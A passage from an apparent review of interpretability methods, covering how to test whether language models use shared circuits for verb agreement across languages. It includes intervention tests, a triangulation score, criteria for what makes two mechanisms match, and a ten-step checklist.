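| Remove the circuit | The preference for the right verb falls by at least a set amount |
| Insert the circuit's values from a sentence with the other number | The preference moves towards the other verb by at least a set amount |
| Insert its values from a translation with the same number | Almost nothing changes |
| Change only components that signal the language or script | Almost nothing changes |

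The last test controls for surface cues. If patching a language signal changes the verb's number, the circuit's apparent effect may come from the prompt's language. The second test also limits how much the inserted values can differ from the original ones, which prevents a circuit from passing just because an extreme value disrupted the model.

The triangulation score T is the proportion of interventions, sampled from a mixture chosen in advance, that give the required result. Long accepts a circuit only if T reaches a threshold η both overall and in the language where the circuit scores lowest. Researchers set η by running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random components or components chosen to predict something irrelevant, and picking a threshold that only a small share of placebos reach.

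Long allows each language to have its own circuit, with different parts. Researchers can train a map that converts values from one language into the format of another before inserting them. This would accommodate, for instance, a model that stores "plural" along different directions in English and Spanish.

That flexibility makes it unclear what a successful transfer shows. Long keeps the examples used to fit the map separate from those used to test the circuit, so the map can't pass by memorising answers. But a flexible map could still learn to convert between two formats that the model never connects. Training a map in the same way for random components would give a useful baseline. A circuit that passes only with a map supports the claim that the two languages use the same algorithm, but not the claim that they share components.

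Averaging the four kinds of test could also hide a failure. If each kind makes up a quarter of the interventions, a circuit that always fails the surface-cue test but always passes the other three has T = 0.75 in every language, so it would pass with a threshold of 0.7. Reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of test would prevent this.

The rule may also reject genuine circuits, because a circuit with backup heads can fail the necessity test. Long acknowledges that several redundant circuits could pass, so a pass does not identify a unique mechanism.

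Long plans to run tests on several model families, mainly using translations in which a person's gender matters, but reports no results. The paper therefore offers a standard for future work but doesn't show how many known circuits would meet it.

### What has to match for two mechanisms to be the same

Long allows for different parts, which raises the question of how different two circuits can be and still count as the same. Trott lists five kinds of correspondence and considers only function strictly necessary. Two circuits must do the same job, but they can do it in different places or form at different times. Matches in position, timing, connections or geometry strengthen the case that the mechanisms are the same.

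Models can have attention heads that do the same thing but are in different places. Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training runs per size, each with different random starting values. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in each run, after about 2 billion tokens of text, but often in different places. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run.

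Trott mainly asks whether a finding about one model holds for another, though he notes that findings could also vary with the prompt. Changing the prompt's language would be one example.

How much the circuits for two languages must have in common depends on what researchers want to do. A shared algorithm may be enough to describe how models handle agreement in both languages. Predicting whether an edit or safety training in English will carry over to Spanish requires more than a shared algorithm, because such changes act on particular components.

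### Checklist for a claim of sharing

The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends starting by identifying what varies between the texts, such as language, script, tense or meaning, and ending by checking whether an intervention has the predicted effect in each language. The controls below follow that order, with agreement in English and Spanish as the example.

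1. State whether the claim is about active components, necessity, interchangeable values or the algorithm.
2. Use the same sentence templates in both languages, in the same proportions. If the claim is that script makes no difference, test one language in two scripts.
3. Use the same scoring method and the same size of circuit for both languages, then repeat the comparison with a second method.
4. Search for the English circuit at least three times, using different prompts, and compare its overlap with the Spanish circuit to the overlap between the English searches.
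5. Report the overlap expected by chance and the overlap with circuits for other tasks in both languages.
6. Measure how faithfully the English circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on Spanish sentences, and the reverse, keeping only the selected connections.
7. Remove the English circuit and measure the damage to Spanish agreement. Compare it with the damage from removing random components in the same layers and from removing a circuit for another task. Test groups of components as well as single ones, in case of backups.
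8. Insert a plural value from English into a singular Spanish sentence and check that the verb becomes plural. Then insert a singular value from English and check that the verb stays singular.
9. Change the language signal alone and check that the verb's number stays the same.
10. Report the results for each language and each model separately. Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between two circuit measures when they pooled five models, but an average of only 0.01 within each model.
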